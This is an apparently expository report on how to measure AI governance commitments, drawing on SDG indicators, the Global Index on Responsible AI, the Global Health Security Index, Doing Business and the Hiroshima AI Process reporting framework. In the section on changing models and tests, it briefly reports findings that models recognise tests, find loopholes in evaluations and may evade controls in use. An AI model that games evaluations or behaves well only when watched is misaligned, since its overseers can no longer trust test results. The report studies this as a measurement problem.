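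An indicator may also have some data but too little to show progress. For Goals 5, 11, 13 and 16, which cover gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice, less than 30% of the trend data were available, even though a trend needs only two data points since 2015. The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) could therefore assess only 139 of the 169 targets. Of these, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were moving too slowly and 15% had fallen below their 2015 baseline. The 36% comes to about 50 targets, or 30% of all 169. Anyone quoting such a percentage for an AI initiative should say how many commitments it leaves out.

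Money was part of the problem. One early estimate put the cost of monitoring the SDGs at $1 billion a year, and another put it at almost $3 billion a year for low- and middle-income countries alone. These estimates may not have influenced the choice of indicators, and most of the extra funding countries expected never arrived. The United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026) explains that international agencies often fill gaps in national data with their own estimates. Countries sometimes disputed these figures, and the disputes occasionally blocked publication.

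An AI initiative could adopt the tiers almost unchanged. The number of published safety frameworks would be a Tier I indicator, because anyone can count them today. Hours of outside testing would be Tier II, since the method is simple but few companies publish the figure. A measure of whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker would probably be Tier III. Publishing all three with their tiers would show signatories which methods and data they still need to fund. But the initiative should choose far fewer than 234 indicators, and it can't take 28 months to agree on them, because developers will have replaced the models by then.

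### The Global Index on Responsible AI

Researchers outside government have already built a large set of indicators for AI policy. The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, published the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in 2026. It covers 135 countries and territories from November 2023 to September 2025. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, set out the method. The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and governments' own use of AI. Within each dimension, the score combines three "pillars" of evidence, and a separate indicator can reduce the total:

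| Part of the index | Indicators | Evidence | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 17 | Laws, strategies, guidelines and government programmes | 60% | Outputs |
| Civil society engagement | 5 | Work by civil society groups, and official channels for consulting them | 10% | Mostly outputs of groups outside government |
| Enabling conditions | 15 | Existing datasets on, for example, the rule of law and cybersecurity | 30% | Background conditions |
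| Unacceptable-risk uses | 1 | Credible reports of governments using AI for social scoring, biometric surveillance and similar purposes | Cuts the total by 4% to 10% | Government conduct, the closest to an outcome |

Researchers in each country looked for public documents and answered a questionnaire about them. A coordinator or regional supervisor checked the answers, an independent reviewer checked them again, and a central team then compared them across countries. In all, they assessed 376 policy frameworks (such as laws, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives.

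For each of the 17 policy indicators, such as children's rights or public procurement, a country can earn up to 22 points. Its policy frameworks can earn up to 16 of these. Up to 12 depend on the type of document, with 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. A framework can earn one more point each for applying across sectors, for consultation, for provisions on implementation and for covering the whole topic. An exemption for defence and security cuts the framework's score by 10%. The other 6 points are for initiatives, with 2 points each for up to three. The total is then rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

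Suppose a country has only a guideline, which applies to everyone in every sector but covers half the topic. It gets 7 + 1 + 0.5 = 8.5 points. If the government also holds three training workshops to implement the guideline, the country gets 6 more points, for a total of 14.5 and a score of 66. A country with a perfect law but no initiatives gets 16 points, for a score of 73. Many people would expect a wider gap between a guideline with some workshops and a comprehensive binding law.

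This happens because the scoring rules count initiatives without measuring their quality, so a workshop scores as much as an independent oversight body. A binding document scores only one point more than a non-binding one of the same type. If a country has two frameworks on a topic, the index averages their scores. A country whose law scores 15 would fall to 11.5 if researchers also recorded a guideline that scores 8, even though the guideline does not weaken the law.

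The 15 enabling conditions come from datasets with different units, which Adeleke and colleagues rescale with the formula

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

and reverse where a high value is bad. They usually fill gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This matters most for places with many gaps, such as Palestine, which lacks data for eight of the 15. Its rank moves by at least ten places if the missing values count as zero instead. The country's final score is

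score = penalty × (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions)

where the penalty is 1 for a country with no documented unacceptable uses, 0.96 for one, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The weights are a judgement rather than a measurement. They adapt those of the first edition, for which the core team shared out 100 points according to what they thought mattered and how good the data were.

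### What the index found

In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), the average country scored about 35 out of 100. Developed countries averaged 55 and developing countries 27. Of the 135 governments covered, 128 had made some commitment to responsible AI. Where a country had a framework on a topic, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in developing countries. The frameworks were non-binding in 78% of cases in developing countries and 42% in developed ones.

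The 55% figure is generous because it counts workshops as implementation. Training courses and workshops were the most common activity, reported in 70 countries, while only 28 had independent oversight bodies and 22 had monitoring and evaluation systems. Governments were also reluctant to regulate themselves. Only 18% of countries had frameworks requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable-risk uses of AI by 35 governments.

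None of this shows whether AI has become safer or fairer in the countries with high scores. Adeleke and colleagues write that the index does not assess whether policies work or how AI affects people's rights. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation claims more for the index, praising it for showing "whether frameworks reach people, not simply whether they exist on paper".

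AI policy has little influence on the enabling conditions that look like outcomes, such as the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources is an extreme case. When Adeleke and colleagues left out one indicator at a time, this one changed the ranking most, so a country can move up or down an AI index because of its dams and nuclear plants.

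The indicator on unacceptable uses comes closest to measuring what governments actually do with AI. But it depends on someone finding and publishing evidence of such uses, so an open country can look worse than a secretive one. It also lowers scores only slightly. A government with an initial score of 60 and four documented abuses still gets 54, and Adams and colleagues accept that a country engaged in serious violations may score relatively well.

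The index is therefore a good source on which countries have laws, oversight bodies or disclosure rules, but not on whether these protect anyone. An AI initiative could use it as a baseline for promises to legislate, but not by comparing total scores between editions, because Adeleke and colleagues changed the method after the first. They therefore limit comparisons to simpler facts, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is binding.

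### Two ways to combine scores

A composite index is a single score made from several indicators. Designers usually use one of two formulas, in which each x is an indicator's score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1:

Arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With two equally weighted indicators, the arithmetic mean is half of their sum and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. Suppose country A has excellent AI laws but hardly enforces them, while country B is mediocre at both:

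| | Laws | Enforcement | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.90 | 0.10 | (0.90 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = **0.50** | √(0.90 × 0.10) = **0.30** |
| Country B | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0.45 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = **0.45** | √(0.45 × 0.45) = **0.45** |

Country A leads on the arithmetic mean and country B on the geometric mean, although the evidence is the same. Under the arithmetic mean, laws can fully make up for missing enforcement. A country can lose 0.1 on enforcement, gain 0.1 on laws and keep its score, even if this leaves it with no enforcement. The geometric mean allows only partial compensation, and the lower one score falls, the more the other must rise to offset a further fall. A country with no enforcement gets zero, however good its laws are.

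The formulas also reward different reforms. If country A raises either score by 0.1, its arithmetic mean rises to 0.55, so a government that cares about its rank will choose the cheaper reform, which is often passing another law rather than hiring inspectors. Under the geometric mean, better laws would raise its overall score from 0.30 to 0.32, but better enforcement would raise it to 0.42.

For laws and enforcement, the geometric mean seems more suitable, since an unenforced law protects few people and inspectors can do little without a law. The arithmetic mean makes more sense where one thing can replace another, as when a developer might find the same flaws with more outside testers or with more of its own. It can also be justified in a young field. Adeleke and colleagues use it throughout their index and call compensation "vital for contextualizing early-stage development". Many countries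 have passed their first AI policies but not yet enforced them, and a geometric mean could give them all a zero, which would hide the differences between them.

Their own test of the geometric mean avoids this by adding 50 to each pillar's score beforehand and subtracting 50 from the result. This also makes the formula penalize uneven scores much less. On a scale of 0 to 100, country A would score about 42 instead of 30, while country B would stay at 45.

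The ranking also depends on the weights. Country A leads only if laws get more than about 44% of the weight under the arithmetic mean, or more than about 68% under the geometric mean. A designer could therefore make country A win under either formula by adjusting the weights, which is a good reason to fix the formula and weights before anyone has seen the scores.

Designers can at least show how much these choices affect a ranking. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated theirs in 47 ways, with different scaling, weights and formulas, and published a range of ranks for each country. Norway ranked 1st (range 1 to 1), China 42nd (40 to 72) and South Africa 77th (48 to 79). These ranges come only from versions that use the arithmetic mean, but Adeleke and colleagues found that the geometric mean changed the ranking most. The published ranges therefore understate how much a country's rank depends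 on the formula.

### When to publish a profile instead

A profile gives a separate score for each indicator or commitment. The *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) publishes both a ranking of countries and a dashboard that rates each goal separately, with a category for missing data. A single number attracts attention and helps readers choose a few countries out of 135 to examine more closely. It is also harmless when the indicators measure nearly the same thing, because the formula for combining them then hardly matters.

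A profile is better than a single score when readers need to know what to fix. Country A needs inspectors and country B needs both better laws and more inspectors, but readers could not learn this from the scores 0.50 and 0.45. A profile is also better when switching between reasonable formulas or weights would change the ranking, or when signatories have data for different indicators. Adams and colleagues mostly used plain counts in their report, partly because scores involve choices that readers cannot easily see. A count of 55 countries with a framework on children's rights in AI is clearer than an average score for the topic.

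Reviews of AI initiatives should normally publish a profile, with a separate verdict on each promise, rather than an average score. Averaging lets a kept promise make up for a broken one, but signatories made each promise separately and never agreed to that. Most initiatives also have few enough signatories that readers can compare them without a ranking. If the secretariat wants a headline result, it can count the verdicts. "Four promises kept, one broken and two without evidence" is still short and, unlike "0.57", shows readers that a promise was broken.

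## Testing whether the indicators measure results

A separate verdict on each promise is only as reliable as the indicator it is based on. An indicator can be easy to collect and score, yet improve while the result it is meant to measure gets worse. Designers should test for this before the first review, because signatories with good scores will defend an indicator once it exists.

### Measuring the wrong thing

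A published safety framework might be evidence of how safe a company's models are, or it might show only that the company can write a good document. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether an indicator measures what its designer wanted to measure (the "construct").

COVID-19 was an unusually hard test of the well-known Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores 195 countries out of 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, and they released it in late 2019, shortly before the pandemic. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Two years later, the United States had the world's highest death toll, at more than 700,000 (Patel and Sridhar,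 2021, *Toward better pandemic preparedness*). Large countries tend to have large death tolls, so this alone is weak evidence against the index.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 rich and middle-income countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, although it was joint 35th in the index. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. But the data were poor. New Zealand had an impossible recovery rate of 124%, and the United Kingdom and three other countries had rates below 1%, probably because they hardly counted recoveries.

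The relationship between scores and death rates also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that in a group of European countries, higher preparedness scores at first went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By July 2021 the correlation was −0.55, so countries with higher scores now tended to have lower death rates. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.)

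*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) provides much stronger evidence against the index. The study covered 177 countries, and the researchers corrected for under-reporting and adjusted for age, income and other differences. They found no meaningful association between the GHS Index or the other preparedness measures and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship," Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, told Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*. Trust in government and in other people was associated with infection rates.

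Other researchers then found a relationship. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, because these depend less on how well a country diagnoses the disease. For 183 countries they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all ages of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

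If a country had 20,000 excess deaths and US death rates would have produced 10,000, its ratio is 2. Before this adjustment for age, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11. After the adjustment it was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The correlation remained after adjusting for national income.

The link between index scores and excess deaths disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. The estimates came from models, since many poor countries do not record all deaths. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, the main estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. Three of the eight authors also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

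In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson found that higher scores predicted lower mortality in countries with land borders but not on islands, where closing the border could make up for weak health systems.

The remaining dispute is largely about wealth. Dieleman and others argued in 2024 that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for national income. Boyd and colleagues controlled for both income and corruption and still found their link. But Jang, Choi and colleagues found in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) that the link across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021 weakened when they compared countries at similar stages of development. They conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

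The results for the index's individual categories support this reading. The "risk environment" category, which includes government effectiveness and inequality, had the strongest link with mortality and was the only one whose link held across all three sets of death estimates. The index may therefore have predicted deaths mainly by measuring how well a country is governed, and much less by measuring its laboratories and emergency plans.

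Ledesma and colleagues defend the index as an inventory of resources and plans, not intended to predict how countries would do in a crisis. That is reasonable, but an inventory measures inputs and outputs, so its users should not count a high score as a result.

AI indices could mislead in the same way. If countries with high scores in the Global Index on Responsible AI had fewer AI harms, the reason might be their courts rather than their AI policies, because the index also scores the rule of law. Designers can check for this by writing down in advance which outcome each indicator should predict. They can then test each part of an index separately, comparing similar signatories and using more than one source of outcome data.

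A reviewer could test whether the companies with the best safety frameworks also do best when outsiders attack their models, but METR counted only twelve companies with frameworks. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The GHS Index's correlation of −0.39 was significant across 183 countries but would not be across twelve companies. Reviewers will therefore seldom be able to validate an AI indicator statistically, and should treat most of them as unproven.

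### Gaming and pressure

A valid indicator can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people then have a reason to improve their score on it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

The World Bank's Doing Business index, which scored countries on their regulation of small and medium-sized firms, shows how much a ranking can achieve and how it can go wrong. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that the index grew from 5 indicators for 133 countries to 12 for 190. Governments changed their rules even though the Bank had no explicit mandate over business regulation.

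Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, argue that the ranking worked by influencing people whose opinions mattered to governments, such as investors and voters. They cite media coverage and data on regulation, which indicate that the ranking prompted reforms. In a survey experiment, it changed how professional investors saw investment opportunities. In India, several agencies worked together on the country's position. The experiment is good evidence that investors paid attention. The data on reforms are less conclusive, because a government that wanted more investment might have changed some of the same rules without a ranking.

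The ranking's influence also gave people a reason to tamper with it. After internal reports in June 2020 of irregular data in the 2018 and 2020 editions, the World Bank paused the next edition and started reviews and audits. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) reports that insiders at the Bank, under pressure from governments, pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so. The Bank ended the series on 16 September 2021.

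The researchers scored governments that own and oversee the Bank, their employer. An AI secretariat that depends on signatories for its budget would have the same conflict of interest when scoring them.

The Kathmandu Post's *World Bank Group suspends Doing Business report* (2021) noted that the Bank had promised a new approach. The successor report, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024. It publishes its detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores, and it rates countries by topic without an overall ranking. Publishing the data makes it harder to alter a score unnoticed after the evidence has been collected, but does less to stop someone from influencing the experts who supply that evidence. Dropping the overall ranking reduces the incentive to cheat, but may also reduce the pressure to reform.

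The two problems with Doing Business, narrow reforms and altered data, need different checks. A government that reforms only the rules in the index makes a real change, but perhaps not the one firms most needed. Reviewers can detect this by also tracking a related indicator that carries no reward, such as firms' own reports of dealing with officials. If only the rewarded indicator improves, the reform was probably narrow. Altered data call for an audit in which people who don't answer to the signatories re-score a random sample from the original evidence. The secretariat should also publish every change to a score, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it.

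Companies could game the incident-alert promise by leaving late alerts out of their logs. A company that sent timely alerts for eight of ten events could raise its score from 0.8 to 1 by omitting the other two, although nobody would have received a faster alert. A reviewer could look for this by comparing the log with incidents that customers, security researchers or whistleblowers have described. A cluster of alerts at 71 hours would also be worth investigating. Companies may just be working to deadlines, but staff could be adjusting the recorded start times.

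### Changes in detection

Counts of incidents can mislead even if everyone is honest. The number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and how many of them people notice and report:

reports = true incidents × share reported

Suppose a new initiative makes AI safer and also persuades companies to report more:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 150 | −25% |
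| Share reported | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Reports | 40 | 75 | +88% |

Anyone who sees only the last row will conclude that AI has become much more dangerous. With this fall in incidents, the number of reports would drop only if the share reported stayed below about 27%. An initiative that improves reporting will therefore often look like a failure in its first years. A failing initiative can also look successful, because companies that stop looking for incidents will report fewer.

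This happened with COVID-19, when well-prepared countries looked worse partly because they counted more of their cases. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries reported 28% of their infections by the end of 2021, against 0.45% in sub-Saharan Africa. A 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with a 15% higher share of infections reported. After correcting for differences in reporting, they found that a 10% higher score was associated with about 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days. The correction relies on modelled infections, which are uncertain for the same reason as modelled deaths.

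To correct a count of reported incidents, a reviewer needs to estimate the share that companies report. One method is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish and which compares two separately compiled lists. Suppose that before the initiative, companies report 40 incidents. Hospitals, journalists and customers tell the reviewer about 50 incidents, 10 of which are also in the companies' reports. The companies therefore seem to report 10 ÷ 50 = 20% of incidents, which suggests a total of 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. After the initiative, companies report 75 incidents, and outsiders find 40, 20 of which are also in the companies' reports. That suggests a reporting rate of 20 ÷ 40 = 50% and a total of 75 ÷ 0.5 = 150.

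Because the lists are so short, sampling error alone gives a range of about 120 to 360 incidents before the initiative and 115 to 215 after it. The reviewer could say that the rise in reports is no evidence of more incidents, but not that incidents had fallen. The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But spectacular incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimated total too low and reporting look more complete than it is.

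Changes in definitions have the same effect as changes in detection. For example, the number of official reports may jump in 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, whether or not AI gets safer. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July 2026 expert dialogue warned that differing reporting methods could prevent meaningful comparison between jurisdictions. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Reviewers should mark every change in definition on a graph of incidents and count incidents under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

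Another option is to count only incidents that are hard to miss, such as deaths or hospital closures. In the COVID-19 data, the share of infections that countries reported worldwide rose from 2.7% in the first 100 days to 6.7% later and then fell to 4.4%, while the share of deaths reported hardly changed. Counts of severe events are less affected by changes in reporting, but there are far fewer such events to count.

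### Rare events

If serious incidents are rare, their number will vary a lot from year to year by luck. Suppose a reviewer expects two serious incidents a year without a policy and one with it. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of exactly k in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number and e is about 2.718. The probability of a quiet year, with no more than one incident, is P(0) + P(1):

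- Without the policy: e^(−2) × (1 + 2) = 0.41
- With the policy: e^(−1) × (1 + 1) = 0.74

A quiet year is therefore quite likely even if the policy did nothing. A reviewer who began with even odds on whether the policy had halved incidents or had no effect should, after a quiet year, put the chance that it worked at 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.41), or 64%. A bad year is not conclusive either, because two or more incidents will still occur in about one year out of four under a policy that halves the risk.

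Longer periods help a great deal. In this table, a "good result" means no more incidents than the reviewer would expect if the policy worked:

| Years observed | Good result | Probability without the policy | Probability with the policy | Chance that the policy worked, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 incident or fewer | 0.41 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 or fewer | 0.07 | 0.62 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 or fewer | 0.01 | 0.58 | 98% |

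These figures are optimistic for AI. One flaw in a popular model could cause several incidents at once, and such clustering makes the yearly count more erratic, so a quiet year would prove even less. The underlying rate will also change. If people run twice as many AI agents and each one is half as risky, the number of incidents stays the same. A reviewer should therefore also report incidents relative to use, for example per million hours of agents' work, if companies will supply the usage data.

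Few governments would want to wait ten years for an answer. The UN's scientific panel on AI warns, in Tanner and colleagues' summary, that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Combining data from many companies gives an answer sooner, and so does counting near misses. If a reviewer expected 40 near misses a year, chance alone would produce 20 or fewer less than once in a thousand years. But the number recorded depends heavily on how hard companies look, so the reviewer would have to check that detection had not changed. The reviewer would also have to show that near misses and serious incidents have similar causes, since a company might eliminate many trivial failures without fixing the dangerous ones.

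### Changing models and tests

Waiting for more data works less well for AI than in most fields, because what reviewers are measuring may change in the meantime. The UN panel's report puts the doubling time of AI agents' capacity for software tasks at roughly four to seven months. If that pace lasts, capacity will multiply by about 3 to 8 in a year and by 11 to 64 in two years. A test that was difficult at one review may be trivial by the next, and evaluators will replace it with a harder one.

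This breaks the comparison with the baseline. Suppose a company's model withstands 80% of attacks in one review, and its successor withstands 70% of the attacks in a new, harder test two years later. The company seems to have become worse at protecting its models. But the reviewer can run both tests on both models:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | **80%** | 50% |
| New model | 95% | **70%** |

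A simple review would publish only the two bold figures. The new model is better on both tests. This check is impossible if the company has deleted the old model, so a commitment should require signatories to keep reviewed models available to evaluators until the next review. Evaluators also need to keep part of the old test secret, because if the questions were in the new model's training data, the rise from 80% to 95% could be partly due to memorization.

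Even a well-designed test may not show how a model behaves in use. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still score very well. Tests also differ from ordinary use because customers give models tools, data and instructions that no tester thought of.

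Harm can also occur before a model is released. One participant in the July dialogue cited a breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. An indicator that covers only released models would miss an incident like this.

Reviewers can check the indicators by comparing test results with data from actual use. For example, they could sample what a company's agents did for customers and see whether the agents evaded controls as rarely as they did in tests. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the dialogue broadly agreed on the need for more such data, and several also wanted continuous assessment, but participants saw obstacles to collecting the data. Customers' privacy is one likely obstacle, and companies have little incentive to publish figures that make their own tests look bad. Until such data exist, a review should describe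 test scores as evidence of what a model did under test conditions.

### What international texts count as success

The definition of a good result can change between reviews as well. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, studied 13 documents on AI that European Union bodies, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe had issued since 2018. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand, and software grouped the contents of all 13 into topics. The team sorted the resulting 157 concepts into ten themes under four headings. The last column of this table adds possible measures, which the study itself does not propose:

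| Heading | Examples of concepts | What a reviewer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical issues | Transparency, robustness, computing resources | How often a released model fails when conditions change |
| Uses | Healthcare, education, the digital economy | Correct diagnoses with and without AI |
| Risks and harms | Discrimination, democracy, human dignity | Differences in error rates between groups. Dignity has no obvious measure |
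| Governance | Testing, certification, incident reporting, AI literacy | Mostly outputs, such as the number of certified systems |

The documents generally express the hope that AI will bring economic and social benefits once protections are in place, but they have less in common in the details. Only 18 of the 75 concepts that the researcher found by hand appear in all six. Golpayegani and colleagues warn that institutions use terms such as "trustworthy" for different values, and that a gap remains between these values and ways to put them into practice. They recommend technical standards and benchmarks to close this gap.

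The study is a better guide to what international bodies talk about than to what they would accept as success. For example, "computing resources" is a topic in the documents, but more computing is not obviously a good result. Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, so the themes lean towards European concerns.

Its evidence of change over time is more useful to reviewers. The EU's early texts emphasise ethical principles, including accountability, while its later ones are mainly about risk management and compliance. A government that reported on ethics in 2019 and on compliance in 2026 might appear to have made great progress when only the subject of its reports had changed. Reviewers should therefore fix the definition of success when a commitment takes effect. If signatories later change it, reviewers should apply both the old and new definitions for one review.

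There is still little evidence on which kinds of AI agreement produce good results. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel has planned a brief on how effective governance instruments are, but had not published it by 11 August 2026. They expected it before the panel's next annual report, which will inform the UN dialogue in May 2027.

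## Collecting reports from companies and governments

Much of the evidence for AI indicators has to come from the signatories, because few outsiders know how a company tests an unreleased model or which algorithms a ministry uses. Initiatives usually gather this evidence through self-reporting, in which signatories answer set questions about their own conduct. Self-reporting costs little, and signatories accept it more readily than inspections, but they can leave out whatever makes them look bad.

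The main example in AI is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework. It is a questionnaire about the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 as part of that process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework.

### How self-reporting works

Self-reporting usually has five steps, and the HAIP framework follows them closely:

1. The secretariat turns the commitments into questions. The HAIP code lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks and labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD covers them in seven sections of questions.
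2. Each organisation collects answers from its engineers, lawyers and security staff, and attests that they are true to the best of its knowledge.
3. The secretariat checks that the form is complete and publishes it.
4. The secretariat analyses all the reports together to find common practices and gaps.
5. After a set period, the organisation files a new report, which readers can compare with the old one.

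In the third step, under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good.

The same rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that contradicts its report. This threat gives the framework a little accountability, but somebody has to notice the contradiction first, and the OECD's staff don't look for it.

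### The first round of reports

G7 ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code in March 2024. That summer, 20 organisations in ten countries tested a draft reporting framework, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 with 39 mostly open-ended questions and no limit on the length of answers.

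Nineteen organisations had reported by early May 2025, and 25 by the end of the year. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. Some OECD pages imply that it covered all 25, but the last five arrived after publication. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical labels. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

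This is a useful description of what organisations chose to report, but it can't show whether the code changed their behaviour, because the reports had no baseline from before the code.

### What outsiders could learn from them

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines how useful the reports were to other people. The team came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, received 110 survey responses, and interviewed companies, campaigners and people who had helped design the framework.

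They found that organisations covered different things when answering the same questions. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of specific models, and one wrote mostly about specific models. Eight answered mainly as developers of AI, six answered mainly as users, and the rest mixed the two or took another approach.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of about 18. In the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled, Microsoft's report is the longest, and Anthropic's, at 10 pages, is shorter than the school's, at 14. Length is a poor measure of content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted a 43-page report even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

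The answers were also hard to use as evidence. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. Suppose a company writes, "We have a process for escalating serious incidents to senior management." Staff may have used that process twelve times last year or never, or the company may have written the process last week. The sentence is true in all three cases, so a reviewer learns little from it.

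About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. This saves work, but a company can edit or delete the linked page, and then nobody can compare this year's answer with last year's. Bogen and colleagues observe that the developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail in their reports and pointed to their own publications instead. Those publications may be very informative, and readers who looked only at the HAIP reports would underestimate what these companies disclose. But if they followed every link, they would have to work out which parts answered the question.

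The problem came partly from the questionnaire. Many of its questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encourages respondents to answer yes and add a paragraph of general description.

These findings about the reports are solid because the reports are public and anyone can check them. The survey is weaker evidence because the team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group to respond. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also give Brookings unrestricted funding, and one author has since joined Amazon Web Services, though the study does criticize large developers.

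### What companies gained, and why they oppose scores

Companies seem to have benefited more from writing the reports than outsiders did from reading them. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven Japanese and four American. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's answers. Many said the work had made departments coordinate and built a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Some had only needed to rearrange published material, while others had to gather new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise internally.

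Participants had different reasons for taking part. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD or influence over future laws, and others wanted to reach business customers or the general public. This helps explain why the reports differed so much, since an engineer at a client company needs test procedures and a student looking for a job needs a plain explanation.

The evidence of internal benefits comes from people with some interest in believing their work was worthwhile. The other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not give interviews. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether the exercise had encouraged them to change their policies, but their study does not include a tally of the answers. It is plausible that reporting improved coordination in some companies, but nobody has shown that it made their models safer.

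In June 2025 Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports, with a sample ranking, to a meeting of companies, officials and academics in Tokyo. Some participants objected strongly. The OECD found the same hostility to ranking and explains that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part.

A scorer can give companies credit for supplying the number of incidents and the evidence behind it, whatever the number is. This addresses the valid concern about honesty, since a careless scorer would reward companies that do not look for incidents.

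The argument about participation is harder to answer, because a company loses little by leaving a voluntary scheme. But companies also have a self-interested reason to make this argument. Bogen and colleagues point out that they may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Anyone can score public reports, so the OECD can't prevent rankings by declining to produce one. Ema and colleagues suggest leaving audits to separate schemes and warn that companies would write their reports to score well if scores became important. A reasonable compromise would be for the OECD to publish companies' answers to each question side by side, with no overall ranking.

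### Version 2.0

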